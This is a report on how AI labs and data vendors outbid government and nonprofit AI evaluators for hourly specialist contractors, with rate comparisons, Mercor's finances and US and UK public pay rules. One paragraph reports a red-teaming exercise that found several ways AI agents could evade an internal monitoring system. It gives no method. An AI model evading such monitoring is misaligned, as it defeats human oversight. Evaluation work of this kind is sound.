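# Pay competition between AI labs and independent evaluators for specialist contractors

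## Who hires specialists to train AI models and who hires them to check the models

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, first train a model on an enormous body of text. People then prepare questions, good answers to those questions, and judgments about which of the model's own answers are better, and the lab trains the model further on this material. When labs wanted a chatbot that wrote fluently, people without special training could do much of this work. Labs now want models that can handle a contract dispute or a difficult diagnosis, so they need lawyers and doctors. They hire many of them as specialist contractors, who have professional or research expertise, are paid by the hour or the task, and are not employees.

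Independent evaluators, which are government institutes or nonprofits that test AI models they did not build, want similar specialists. One of their tests, or evaluations, might measure how much a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and they would struggle to design that test or judge the answers without a virologist. Labs and evaluators therefore both look for experts to hire by the hour. The worry is that labs will outbid evaluators, leaving them with less experienced people, and that governments and the public will then rely on checks that are worse than they look.

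### The buyers

AI labs get much of their specialist labour through data vendors, which recruit contractors and sell their work to the labs. Mercor is a large vendor whose finances have partly leaked. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, it took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI compete with Mercor.

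Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company's network has more than five million experts. If both figures are right, only about 0.6% of the network is working at any given moment. Foody adds that labs and Mercor's corporate customers draw on the same experts, so an evaluator looking for an accountant may be bidding against a bank as well as a lab.

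The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, checks AI models. By February 2024 it had begun testing advanced models before their release, and by May its technical team had grown to more than 30 researchers.

Its American counterpart has changed its name twice. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Some agencies still use the old term, as Giella (2026) reports in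 *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's older notices still use CAISI, and "SI" in the newer ones means AI. Under the mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute makes voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators. It also leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

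The European Union has its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

Among the nonprofits, METR (short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research) measures how much work AI agents can do unaided, Epoch AI tracks AI progress and writes difficult mathematics tests, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tests models on practical virology. Evaluators also work for one another. METR gives the EU AI Office technical assistance and partners with AISI, and AISI has funded research at Epoch AI. METR has also run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which give it model access and free usage. METR is therefore independent in the sense that it did not build the models, but it does work with the companies that did.

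Mercor sells evaluations as well as training data, but a vendor that earns 90% of its revenue from model makers does not count as an independent evaluator, even if its tests are good.

### Five jobs for a specialist

In November 2024 AISI launched a bounty for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities, in effect paying outsiders to write its test questions. The writers need expertise because they have to know which step of a dangerous procedure people fail at. Testing a model on textbook facts does little to show whether it could get someone past that step.

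Someone also has to check the answer key, the answers that an evaluation treats as correct. AISI wrote in 2024 about a common, quick method of putting hundreds of questions to a model and scoring the answers automatically. Errors in the key make those scores less accurate. Suppose a test has 200 questions and the key is wrong on ten of them. A model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, and a model that repeats the key-writer's mistakes gets credit for them. CAISSI's Applied Systems team does a broader version of this check. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, it vets benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, for several kinds of validity, including whether they measure what they are supposed to measure.

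Evaluators also need people whose results they can compare with a model's score. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on a task, and a baseliner is someone paid to attempt the task so that an evaluator can measure that performance. METR's best-known statistic, the time horizon, depends on baseliners. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. To give a model a horizon of one hour, METR has to know which tasks take a skilled person an hour, and the direct way to find out is to time skilled people doing them. Demand for this sort of work may grow. CAISSI has drafted guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much better people perform with a model's help, so a study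 that measures it also needs people working without the model, and their results are in effect a human baseline.

Evaluators also need specialists to grade open-ended answers. In late 2024 AISI published a methodology for testing scientific assistants on long-form tasks, where a model has to produce something closer to a laboratory plan than to a multiple-choice answer. Many different plans can be right, and a plan can contain an error that only a person with bench experience would notice. Evaluators give some of this grading to other language models, and in mid-2025 AISI published a statistical framework for assessing how reliable those automatic graders are. Automatic grading saves specialists' time, but an expert still has to grade a sample to check whether the model grades like an expert.

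The remaining job is red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for harmful or faulty behaviour. In October 2026 METR reported on a red-teaming exercise against the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked on it for three weeks with deep access and found several ways an agent could avoid monitoring. The exercise used researchers from the evaluation field rather than a pool of hourly contractors. Software can also do part of the work. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates attacks on the best-defended systems. An evaluator can probably get further with its own staff in red-teaming than in any of the other four jobs.

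Labs hire contractors for at least three of the five tasks, namely writing, checking and grading. Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, an extract from Josh Dzieza's March 2026 report for The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a contractor with the pseudonym Katya into a Mercor project. Hundreds of people there were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then the ideal answers, then a detailed checklist of what made each answer ideal. The fuller Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), adds that other workers then reviewed the results, and that Katya's next project had her grading real conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The contractor's work is much the same whether an evaluator uses the finished checklist in a test or a lab uses it in a training run. Mercor's *Get paid to work on AI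 projects* offers the two together, as work for professionals to "train and evaluate" models.

Labs also pay for red-teaming, and OpenAI opened a paid network of outside experts for it in 2023. But labs have little use for human baselines in training, where they want an expert's finished answer and the standards behind it rather than a record of how long the expert took or how often they failed. Labs need baselines mainly to compare their models with professionals, as OpenAI did in 2025 with GDPval, a test that draws on work from 44 occupations.

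### What an hour of expertise costs

Three different figures can pass for "what labs pay", and mixing them up is easy.

The advertised rate is the hourly pay in a job posting. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an advertised rate of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys.

The effective rate is what the contractor ends up with: total pay divided by all the hours she spent, including unpaid assessments, training and waiting. As a formula,

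effective rate = advertised rate × paid hours ÷ (paid hours + unpaid hours).

Suppose an attorney who charges $400 an hour spends six unpaid hours on interviews, onboarding and waiting (the six is invented for illustration). Her effective rate is about $377 an hour if the project gives her 100 paid hours, but $250 if it ends after ten. Mercor, for example, paused Katya's first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. The same arithmetic can hurt evaluators. If a nonprofit wants a chemist for one day after a long security check, the unpaid hours are spread over very few paid ones.

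The client price is what the buyer pays the vendor for an hour of work, including the vendor's share. About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting. An hour that earns the contractor $100 therefore costs the client around $150 on average across the company, though individual projects surely differ. The gap between pay and price may also widen. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company forecasts 56% by 2030. If nearly all the remaining revenue still went to contractors, the same $100 hour would then cost about $227.

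Comparing the client price a lab pays a vendor with the hourly rate an evaluator offers a contractor exaggerates how much pay the contractor gives up by choosing the evaluator. But an evaluator that recruits through a vendor also has to pay the client price, so its budget buys fewer hours.

The specialists discussed here work by the hour. Labs also compete with evaluators for full-time researchers, often by offering very large salaries, but that is a separate market in which people also bargain over equity, careers and computing power. Staff salaries matter here only where they show what an evaluator can afford to pay contractors. For example, an institute that pays its own scientists a modest government wage may find it awkward to pay a visiting scientist several times as much.

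### Four claims inside one worry

The worry about pay competition combines four claims: labs pay more, both sides want the same people, evaluators get weaker experts as a result, and weaker experts make the checks less reliable. Each could be true while the next is false. Someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together about a 41% chance.

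Labs could pay more than evaluators without competing for the same specialists. Foody writes that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet evaluated the models, and Mercor would like to cover all of them. CAISI concentrates on a few dangerous subjects. High pay for microbiologists might draw people away from a test about pathogens, but high pay for civil rights attorneys does not.

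Evaluators may also be able to share specialists with AI labs. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do this work in their off-hours. Someone in the last group could work for a vendor on weekday evenings and for an evaluator on Saturdays, if their contracts allow it. Evaluators may need only a few dozen people for a study, and some experts will accept less money for work they think is important. How much this helps depends on the speciality. If only a few hundred people in the world have grown the virus in question, a network of five million people is little help.

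The claim that the pay gap leaves evaluators with weaker experts needs evidence that pay is the cause. An evaluator can end up with less experienced people for reasons unrelated to hourly rates. CAISSI employs only US citizens, and at the end of September 2026 all six of its teams were closed to new hires. Those restrictions apply to staff, and outside experts may come in by other routes, but higher hourly rates would not help where such restrictions are the obstacle. "Weaker" is also ambiguous. It can mean fewer years in the field, a lesser credential or worse performance on the actual task, and these do not always go together.

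Less experienced experts might do little harm. In some cybersecurity tests, a program can confirm whether an attack worked, regardless of how senior the person who set the task is. A second reviewer can catch a bad answer key. Other jobs have fewer safeguards against error. A weak baseliner makes the model look more capable relative to people than it is, and a weak red-teamer makes it look safer than it is. An evaluator could match the labs' rates and still publish an unreliable result if it chose its experts badly.

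## Job postings and press reports: what AI labs and data vendors offer

Checking the claim that labs pay more requires a figure for what labs pay, and nobody publishes one directly. Vendors usually hide the lab's name even from the people doing the work. Outsiders can see the vendors' job postings, press reports that quote those postings, and a few company-wide totals.

### Advertised rates by field

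*The AI Training Rate Card* lists median advertised rates, which the job board AITraining.jobs recalculates daily. On 4 December 2026 it covered 3,988 open roles. Among those open to US residents, the median was $90 an hour for red-teaming and AI safety work, and also $90 for mathematics and science. These two categories come closest to what evaluators of dangerous capabilities need. The medians vary widely by vendor. For red-teaming, the median was $50 at Mercor and $150 at AfterQuery, and for mathematics and science it was $37 at Invisible and $114 at AfterQuery.

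For individual professions, the card compares vendors' median hourly rates across all locations:

| Field | Lowest vendor median | Highest vendor median | Vendors compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | 15 |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | 18 |

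Part of the spread in pay comes from vendors hiring in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the top vendor's median pay in a typical kind of work is 4.35 times the bottom vendor's. Vendors probably use the same heading for quite different jobs.

The widest US gap is in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI's median is $300 and Volga Partners' is $24. Surge's median for that heading is also $300 across all locations, which is odd because no vendor in the table exceeds $180 in any of the three professions. Surge may have a handful of very well-paid postings, too few for the card to rank it in medicine or law. Or the high pay may come from other jobs, because the heading is broader than its name. It also includes a Mercor job for a mineral exploration geophysicist at $80–90 an hour, listed as *Geophysics Expert*, and a micro1 job for sales and marketing consultants,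 listed as *Independent Consultant/Entrepreneur*. The micro1 job's page gives a median of $80 for the whole heading in all countries. The $300 is not a useful guide to what a typical doctor could earn.

AITraining.jobs compiles the card by reading vendors' public job boards every hour, and the December figures cover the 28 days up to the 4th. The site seems to use the midpoint when a posting gives a pay range, since it matches the micro1 job's $40–120 to the $80 median. A contractor paid the bottom of that range earns $40, half the median. Some postings give no rate, including 54 of the 350 open roles on the site's *AI Training Coding Jobs* page, where the median is $60.

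The publisher gains when the work looks attractive. It may earn a commission when someone signs up with a vendor through its links, and on its home page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, it offers to find experts for companies that build AI. But it also publishes the $18 and $20 medians, and on the home page it gives a median of only $50 for all kinds of work together. The card is probably a fair summary of what vendors advertise.

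Journalists quote much higher rates. PYMNTS repeats Bloomberg's figures from October 2026: up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. The attorneys' rate is nearly three times the highest vendor median for law, and the physicists' rate is about one and a half times AfterQuery's median for mathematics and science. Only the software figure is close to the rate card. Radiologists at Mercor can earn up to $375, according to Ben's Bites' *A profile of Mercor, which pays ~$2M per day to ~30K experts*, which summarizes a Financial Times article. Outsource Accelerator, summarizing The Wall Street Journal, gives $250 for dermatologists and $150 for poets. An even higher rate appears in the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

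These rates may all be real, but reporters pick out the striking ones. Vendors also give people a financial reason to spread them. In *Compensation & Equity Expert (Total Rewards)*, a closed posting, Mercor offers anyone who refers a recruit 20% of the recruit's earnings, up to four times the recruit's hourly rate. The referrer reaches that cap after the recruit has worked 20 paid hours, and receives $560 if the job pays $140 an hour or $200 if it pays $50 an hour.

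Less striking rates matter more for evaluators. Gadallon's *Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?* quotes an older set of Mercor listings that includes $60–80 an hour for biology PhDs with wet-lab (practical laboratory) experience. These are roughly the people who could judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, and Mercor was offering them about half of what it offered poets. The same set includes $200 an hour for physicians, but for a survey lasting 30 to 45 minutes, so each would earn $100–150.

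### Mercor's averages and the client price

Mercor publishes an average, which should be harder to distort than a list of examples. The average was $86 an hour in January 2026, according to *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026). Business Insider reported that Foody had said on a podcast a few months earlier that it was $95, compared with about $30 at Scale AI and Surge AI. Mercor now lists its "average contracted rate" as $90.

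Mercor does not explain how it calculates its average "contracted rate," but the term sounds like an average across contracts rather than hours worked. If one contractor works two hours at $300 and another works 200 hours at $40, the average across contracts is $170 an hour, but the average across hours is about $43. Foody's comparison with Surge has a similar problem. Surge could pay $30 on average and still advertise a median of $180 to accountants and financiers, if most of its workers do simpler tasks. Mercor's guide for applicants, *AI Trainer Salary*, puts average pay for AI trainers in the United States at $31 an hour, with $100 or more only at the top of the range.

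Mercor's daily payouts offer a partial check, but both published figures come from the company itself. A figure of $2 million a day was on its website in January, and two of its engineers repeated it in May. In *When you go from $2 million a month*, Brazeal and Shimozawa (2026) write that Mercor pays that much to more than 30,000 contractors who are active each week. The Star printed a later figure of $4 million in August, which also appears in Mercor's newsroom.

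Leaked accounts support the lower figure. The Information found gross revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, or about $3.4 million a day. According to *Mercor*, a profile by the investor research firm Sacra, contractors receive 60–70% of gross revenue, which would be $2.0–2.4 million a day. At the same share, paying them $4 million a day would require gross revenue of $2.1–2.4 billion a year. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue was $2 billion in June and $3 billion by the end of October, so $4 million a day in August is also plausible.

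Sacra's payout share also gives an estimate of the client price:

client price = contractor's pay ÷ contractors' share of revenue.

If contractors earn $86 an hour and that is 70% of what the client pays, the client pays $123 an hour. If it is 60%, the client pays $143. Sacra does not show where its range comes from. The Chinese-language account of Mercor's leaked documents is better evidence, although it is also second-hand. It puts the contractors' share at two-thirds, which gives a client price of $129, or $135 with the newer $90 average for pay. At that share, a lab might pay $600 an hour for an attorney who earns $400, or less if Mercor accepts a thinner margin on its most expensive people.

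An evaluator that recruits its own specialists doesn't have to pay a vendor's share. If it can afford $129 an hour, it can match the $86 the vendor pays specialists and have $43 left for finding and vetting people. That may not be enough for a small study, because a search costs about as much for ten experts as for fifty.

### Contract terms

Mercor's posting for an *Expert Model Trainer* shows the usual terms. Mercor offers $50–140 an hour to people with advanced degrees from top universities, a research background and several years at leading firms. They work remotely as independent contractors for about 15–20 hours a week. Mercor can shorten a project or end it early, and it does not accept people on H-1B or STEM OPT status, which many foreign scientists in the United States need to work. Mercor expects these hours but does not guarantee them. Angelo found that its contractors have no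 set hours, and that some log ten a week and others 40 or more.

The fullest account of these terms in practice is Josh Dzieza's March 2026 report, available in full under the Chinese title *你可能會是下個目標*. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, including Katya, the contractor whose first Mercor project ended within days. To get that job, she had given an on-camera interview to an AI, waited a few weeks, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software on her computer. She was offered her second job at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later. Tasks came in bursts, and contractors raced each other for them. Her third project resembled the first, but she also had to find questions that the model would get wrong, with the same amount of time per task and for $8 an hour less.

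Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to described more demands, less time and lower pay as projects went on. People with a grievance may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Some of the workers did well, including a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. Heidi Hagberg, a Mercor spokesperson, replied that project work can pause or end at any time and that many of the workers who complained had expected something more like a full-time job.

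The best-documented rate cut involved less specialized work. Late in 2025 Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people labelled videos for $21 an hour, and invited them to a nearly identical one called Nova at $16. Mercor justified the lower rate in its offer email by promising steadier work and higher limits on hours, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* reported that Hagberg called the workers' claims "inaccurate". Those invited to Nova included Katya, who had been to graduate school. Business Insider also spoke to a worker whose earlier project had closed and reopened in similar form at $10 an hour less.

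Dzieza attributes the intermittent work to the way labs buy data. When a lab finds that its model is weak in chemistry, a vendor recruits chemists. They work until the lab has enough material for a batch, then wait while the lab finds out whether the batch improved the model. The lab may then want more of the same, or only organic chemists, or nothing. A senior employee at one data company told Dzieza that vendors "don't really make promises to people". Higher pay would not make the work steadier. An evaluator that knows it needs six toxicologists for two weeks in March can promise them those two weeks, which a vendor often can't.

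Monitoring is stricter than in most professional jobs. Mercor's software, Insightful, records contractors' computer activity to the second, and the company can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. Vendors argue that they need monitoring to count hours and to stop contractors from passing off a chatbot's answers as their own. Chris, a television producer in Dzieza's report, began switching the software off while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when a task ran over its target time. Dzieza also found confidentiality terms so broad that contractors cannot easily use the experience to win other work.

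Workers are now challenging several of these practices in court. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) covers a proposed class action in California alleging that Surge deliberately misclassified its workers as contractors. California employees have a right to the minimum wage, overtime pay and breaks that contractors generally lack. By March 2026, workers had filed three similar suits against Mercor within six months, and Scale AI was settling another. These claims are unproven, and vendors can argue that people who choose their own hours look more like contractors than employees. If the workers won, vendors would probably have to pay for more of the hours that now go unpaid, and the price to clients would rise.

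### How unpaid hours change the effective rate

A vendor might pay a biologist with wet-lab experience $70 an hour, the middle of the range in Mercor's older listings. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three. If the biologist got three projects from 36 applications, spending half an hour on each application and two unpaid hours on onboarding and waiting for each project, the unpaid time would total 24 hours. All the numbers except the rate and the three successes are illustrative.

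If each project provides 30 paid hours, the biologist's effective rate is $70 × 90 ÷ (90 + 24), or about $55 an hour. If each project stops after ten paid hours, the rate falls to about $39.

Tight target times can do just as much damage. A retail expert in Dzieza's report saw her target drop from eight hours per task to five, then three and a half. Suppose the biologist's tasks take five hours each and the vendor pays for three and a half. She then works about 129 hours to be paid for 90, plus the 24 unpaid hours, and makes about $41 an hour. The retail expert turned off the monitoring software and asked chatbots for help, which vendors forbid. Doing so restores the worker's effective rate, but the lab doesn't get the human expertise it paid for.

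Unpaid hours probably reduce effective pay least for the scarcest specialists. A virologist whom vendors are eager to sign might need only three applications to get three projects. With 90 paid hours at $70, her effective rate would be about $65. An evaluator that paid for every hour could perhaps attract a generalist scientist at a lower advertised rate, but for the virologist this would make up only a few dollars an hour of the difference.

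### What the postings leave out

A posting gives the hourly rate but not how many hours of work are available, which can be roughly estimated from Mercor's totals. Dividing $2 million a day among 30,000 active contractors gives each about $467 a week, or between five and six hours at $86 an hour. At $4 million a day, each gets about $933 a week, or roughly ten hours at $90 an hour. If the true average hourly rate is lower than Mercor's published one, people are working more hours than this, and if the number of contractors has grown since May, the later estimate is too high. Either way, the average looks well short of the 15–20 hours in the posting. That may suit someone with a main job, such as the San Francisco pediatric hospitalist in Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) who works ten hours a week. But someone who needs to replace a salary would earn less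 than $47,000 a year from ten hours a week at $90 an hour, even without gaps between projects.

Postings also don't show how many people a vendor wants or whether it is still hiring. One project can employ 5,000 people, and the *Expert Model Trainer* posting was still up after a year. The number of open roles is therefore a poor measure of demand, and revenue is a better one. The Information reported that the annual gross revenue of Handshake's AI training business had grown from $550 million in January 2026 to nearly $1 billion, as labs paid for lawyers, PhD holders and doctors to grade answers.

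Learning who gets the jobs is even harder. A vendor can ask for candidates from top universities and leading firms, then hire whoever passes an AI interview. Sacra cites a Forbes report of suspected North Korean infiltration of Mercor's network. If the suspicion is correct, Mercor's identity checks have sometimes failed. High rates probably attract experienced people, but the postings do not show how experienced the labs' contractors are, so they cannot establish that evaluators' experts are weaker.

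The buyer may not be a lab. Some of Mercor's customers do not make models. Mercor also builds benchmarks with partners, including a set of 1,749 legal tasks that attorneys wrote with Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. The geophysicist would design and review tests of AI models on mineral exploration data. The posting does not name the customer, which could be a lab or a mining company.

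## Public pay rules: what government institutes can offer

When a government hires specialists, the buyer, the pay limits and the total value of many contracts are public, but the hourly rate a specialist receives rarely is. Vendors advertise rates but don't disclose their buyers. A government institute can appoint an expert directly, borrow one from a university or pay a company for finished work. The limits on these routes differ so much that a single figure for "government pay" would be misleading.

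### The American limit on individual experts

A US agency that wants a particular virologist for a few weeks can appoint her under section 3109 of title 5 of the U.S. Code (2011), which allows intermittent service or temporary service of up to a year. The agency cannot pay her more than the daily equivalent of the top rate on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff, unless Congress has specifically authorized it.

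The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal personnel rules, explains the calculation in OPM's *Expert and Consultant Pay*. An agency takes the annual base salary for the scale's top point (grade 15, step 10), divides it by 2,087 hours and multiplies by eight. For 2026 that gives:

$164,301 ÷ 2,087 = $78.73 an hour

$78.73 × 8 = $629.84 a day

NIST's *2026 Expert and Consultant Daily Wages* (2026) lists the same daily maximum, but NIST suggests starting lower, at the first step of the appropriate grade. For grade 15, that is $484.48 a day, or $60.56 an hour. A manager who wants to pay more must document that the expert's private-sector salary justifies it. The legal ceiling is a little below the $90 hourly median that vendors advertise to US residents for science work, and NIST's suggested starting rate for grade 15 is about a third below that median.

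The ceiling includes any extra pay for living in an expensive city. The most an expert can earn is therefore the same in the institute's San Francisco office as in a cheap town, although regular federal staff in San Francisco get a supplement.

At the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, an expert on a daily rate gets a full day's pay however many hours she works, according to the department's *Expert and consultant pay*. The maximum works out to about $210 an hour if she spends three hours checking an answer key, and $63 an hour if she works ten hours. Few experts are likely to gain from this, because the department expects long days and recommends the daily rate to managers as a way to avoid overtime.

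Experts may also work for nothing if they waive payment in advance. Unpaid experts can keep drawing a salary from their usual employer, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, in which the legal research group LawAI compared ways of bringing AI experts into government. That suits a professor whose university approves, but it doesn't help a freelance chemist who lives on hourly work.

These experts count as federal employees while they serve, so they are not technically contractors. They may not do work that the agency's regular employees do, or fill in during staff shortages. CAISSI's chemistry and biology team already writes benchmarks, so an agency lawyer could decide that an outside expert may advise on the questions but not write them. For some evaluation work, this restriction may be a bigger obstacle than the pay.

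### Borrowing an expert from a university

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency borrow someone from a university or an eligible nonprofit. The two employers negotiate who pays, and the agency can cover all, some or none of the cost. A biology professor can therefore stay on her normal salary while she works on an evaluation. A charity can also give the university money to cover her time.

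This is probably the best American route for an academic whose salary exceeds the expert limit. However, the agency cannot borrow staff from a for-profit company, which rules out the labs and most biotechnology firms. The lending institution can also end the arrangement at any time, and LawAI worries that universities would do so in a crisis, when they need the same people themselves.

Schedule A, a set of special hiring rules, also lets federal institutes hire university faculty for up to 130 working days a year. Appointees generally receive ordinary federal pay, so this does little to attract people who find that pay too low.

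### Why a company can pay more

The $78.73 limit applies to services that an agency buys under section 3109, even from an organization, but not to services bought under ordinary procurement law, according to OPM's fact sheet. If NIST buys a set of chemistry questions from a company under an ordinary procurement contract, the company can pay its chemists any rate it chooses.

*FAR Overhaul*, the current rulebook for federal purchases, bars agencies from awarding advisory contracts to get around pay limits. It also bars them from treating a contractor's staff as their own employees unless a statute allows it, and continuous supervision is a key sign that they are doing so. Agencies may order specific work and review it, so NIST can reject a badly written question, but it should not direct the chemist's daily work.

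It is therefore safest for the agency to buy a result. Suppose NIST has $90,000 and a company charges $150 an hour, of which the chemist gets $100. NIST can buy 600 hours. If it appointed chemists itself at the legal maximum, the same money would cover about 1,140 hours, before employment costs. Buying through a company lets an institute compete on pay, but it gets far fewer hours for its money.

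NIST has used this route for its most sensitive subjects. In August 2025 it signed agreements with Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science under NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025). Their combined ceiling is $3 million. Signature Science (2025) describes this as a limit on the orders NIST can place, so NIST has not promised to spend the money. The agreements can run for five years if NIST takes up every option. Over five years, $3 million is $600,000 a year, which would buy 4,000 hours at $150 an hour, or about two people working full time. That is little specialist labor for a country's chemical and biological testing, although NIST also has its own staff.

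NIST ordered cybersecurity evaluation tasks from Analygence, a small business. The order drew two bids and was worth up to $2.1 million over a year from September 2025, according to HigherGov's listing, *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* (2025). NIST pays by the hour, but the listing doesn't include the rate.

In a March 2025 notice, NIST (2025) also sought firms to build software and AI research tasks, with data on how long human experts take to complete them. It asked for technical staff with three to five years' experience in AI and promised to keep price information confidential. Three to five years is a modest requirement for people who may set the human baseline. A company could offer much more senior staff, but a bidder competing on price would have reason not to.

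Even if Congress lifted the pay limit on individual experts, the US institute couldn't afford many of them, because its budget is the tighter constraint. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. An order the size of Analygence's would take a fifth of the $10 million.

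### Delays, citizenship and clearance

LawAI estimates that even the faster federal hiring routes typically take three to six months. Contracts can take about as long. NIST first posted the chemical and biological notice on 22 April 2025 and made the awards 114 days later. In late May, it was still waiting for approvals under the president's cost-efficiency order and warned bidders that it might have to cancel. Once such agreements are in place, individual orders should be faster.

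A vendor can sometimes start someone the same day, so a specialist with several offers may have taken other work by the time a government offer arrives. LawAI suggests signing specialists up in advance and keeping them on call, which would help with planned evaluations as well as emergencies.

The US institute employs only citizens, which shrinks its hiring pool further, and only citizens can get the security clearances that some of the work requires. LawAI cites a White House finding that 59% of the AI-related doctorates US universities awarded in 2022 went to noncitizens. The share among experienced virologists or chemists could be quite different. Mercor's visa rules also exclude many foreign scientists.

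A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. Much evaluation work needs neither, so an institute can choose from more contractors if it separates the classified part of a study from the rest. For example, a foreign toxicologist might check general chemistry questions for a supplier while cleared staff handle the dangerous ones.

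Conflict-of-interest rules matter most for people who come from the labs. Shares and stock options in an AI company can create a conflict even before the employee can cash them in. Somewhat lighter rules apply to "special government employees", whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. An hourly contractor for a data vendor is less likely to hold lab equity, but the agency would still have to check who else is paying her.

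Specialists can work with a government institute without becoming employees. In December 2025, CAISI, as the institute was then called, invited interest from biosecurity experts, computational biologists and others, and listed guest research and nonprofit collaborations alongside federal jobs. It did not state the pay for any of them. NIST also lists a research associateship through the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August.

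### British salaries

AISI can pay its own staff well above normal civil service rates. UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, a posting for research scientists and engineers with a deadline of 30 September 2026, lists five levels:

| Level | Salary | Part that counts as base pay | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–75,000 | £39,850 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–95,000 | £47,355 | £13,719 |
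| 5 | £105,000–115,000 | £61,620 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–135,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |

The rest of the salary is a "technical allowance", which AISI uses to bring civil service pay closer to the market. The pension contribution, shown in the last column, is 28.97% of base pay only, so at level 7 it is about 15% of the full salary.

A full-time employee with 25 days' leave and eight public holidays works about 1,680 hours a year, assuming a 7.4-hour day. The salary range is therefore £39–86 an hour, or £46–99 with the pension contribution. These salaries are for people who attack and defend language models, and a visiting chemist might get more or less. But they show that AISI could pay a specialist around £80 an hour without paying her more than its most senior researchers.

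The nationality rules are also looser than in the United States. AISI says it may be able to offer roles to people of any nationality. New staff need a criminal record check and basic security vetting, and AISI strongly prefers people who would be eligible for a higher level of vetting.

### British contracts for outside experts

AISI has bought outside help since its first months. An early contract, awarded directly to a supplier, paid £293,151 for 12 weeks of cyber evaluation and advice (UK AISI, 2024). In the same year, AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), awarded a contract titled *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts*. That contract later grew past the threshold for a fuller public notice.

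The chemistry and biology work overlaps closely with what labs buy. In UK AISI's *AISI ChemBio*, the supplier writes questions and grading guides, provides expert human baselines and supports uplift studies in biology. A separate UK AISI tender, worth £950,000 before tax, is for supporting the same kind of study and calibrating automatic graders, which also takes specialists' time.

Other contracts are larger. Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research organization, holds the £5 million contract in UK AISI's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. DSIT (2025) published a £2.3 million contract with a firm called Smarter Society to run a fund for outside evaluations from October 2024 to March 2025. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, advertised for suppliers for work estimated at £19.5 million, on topics ranging from chemistry and biology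 to persuasion and criminal misuse. The £19.5 million is an estimate of future demand, and adding it to the other figures could count some work twice.

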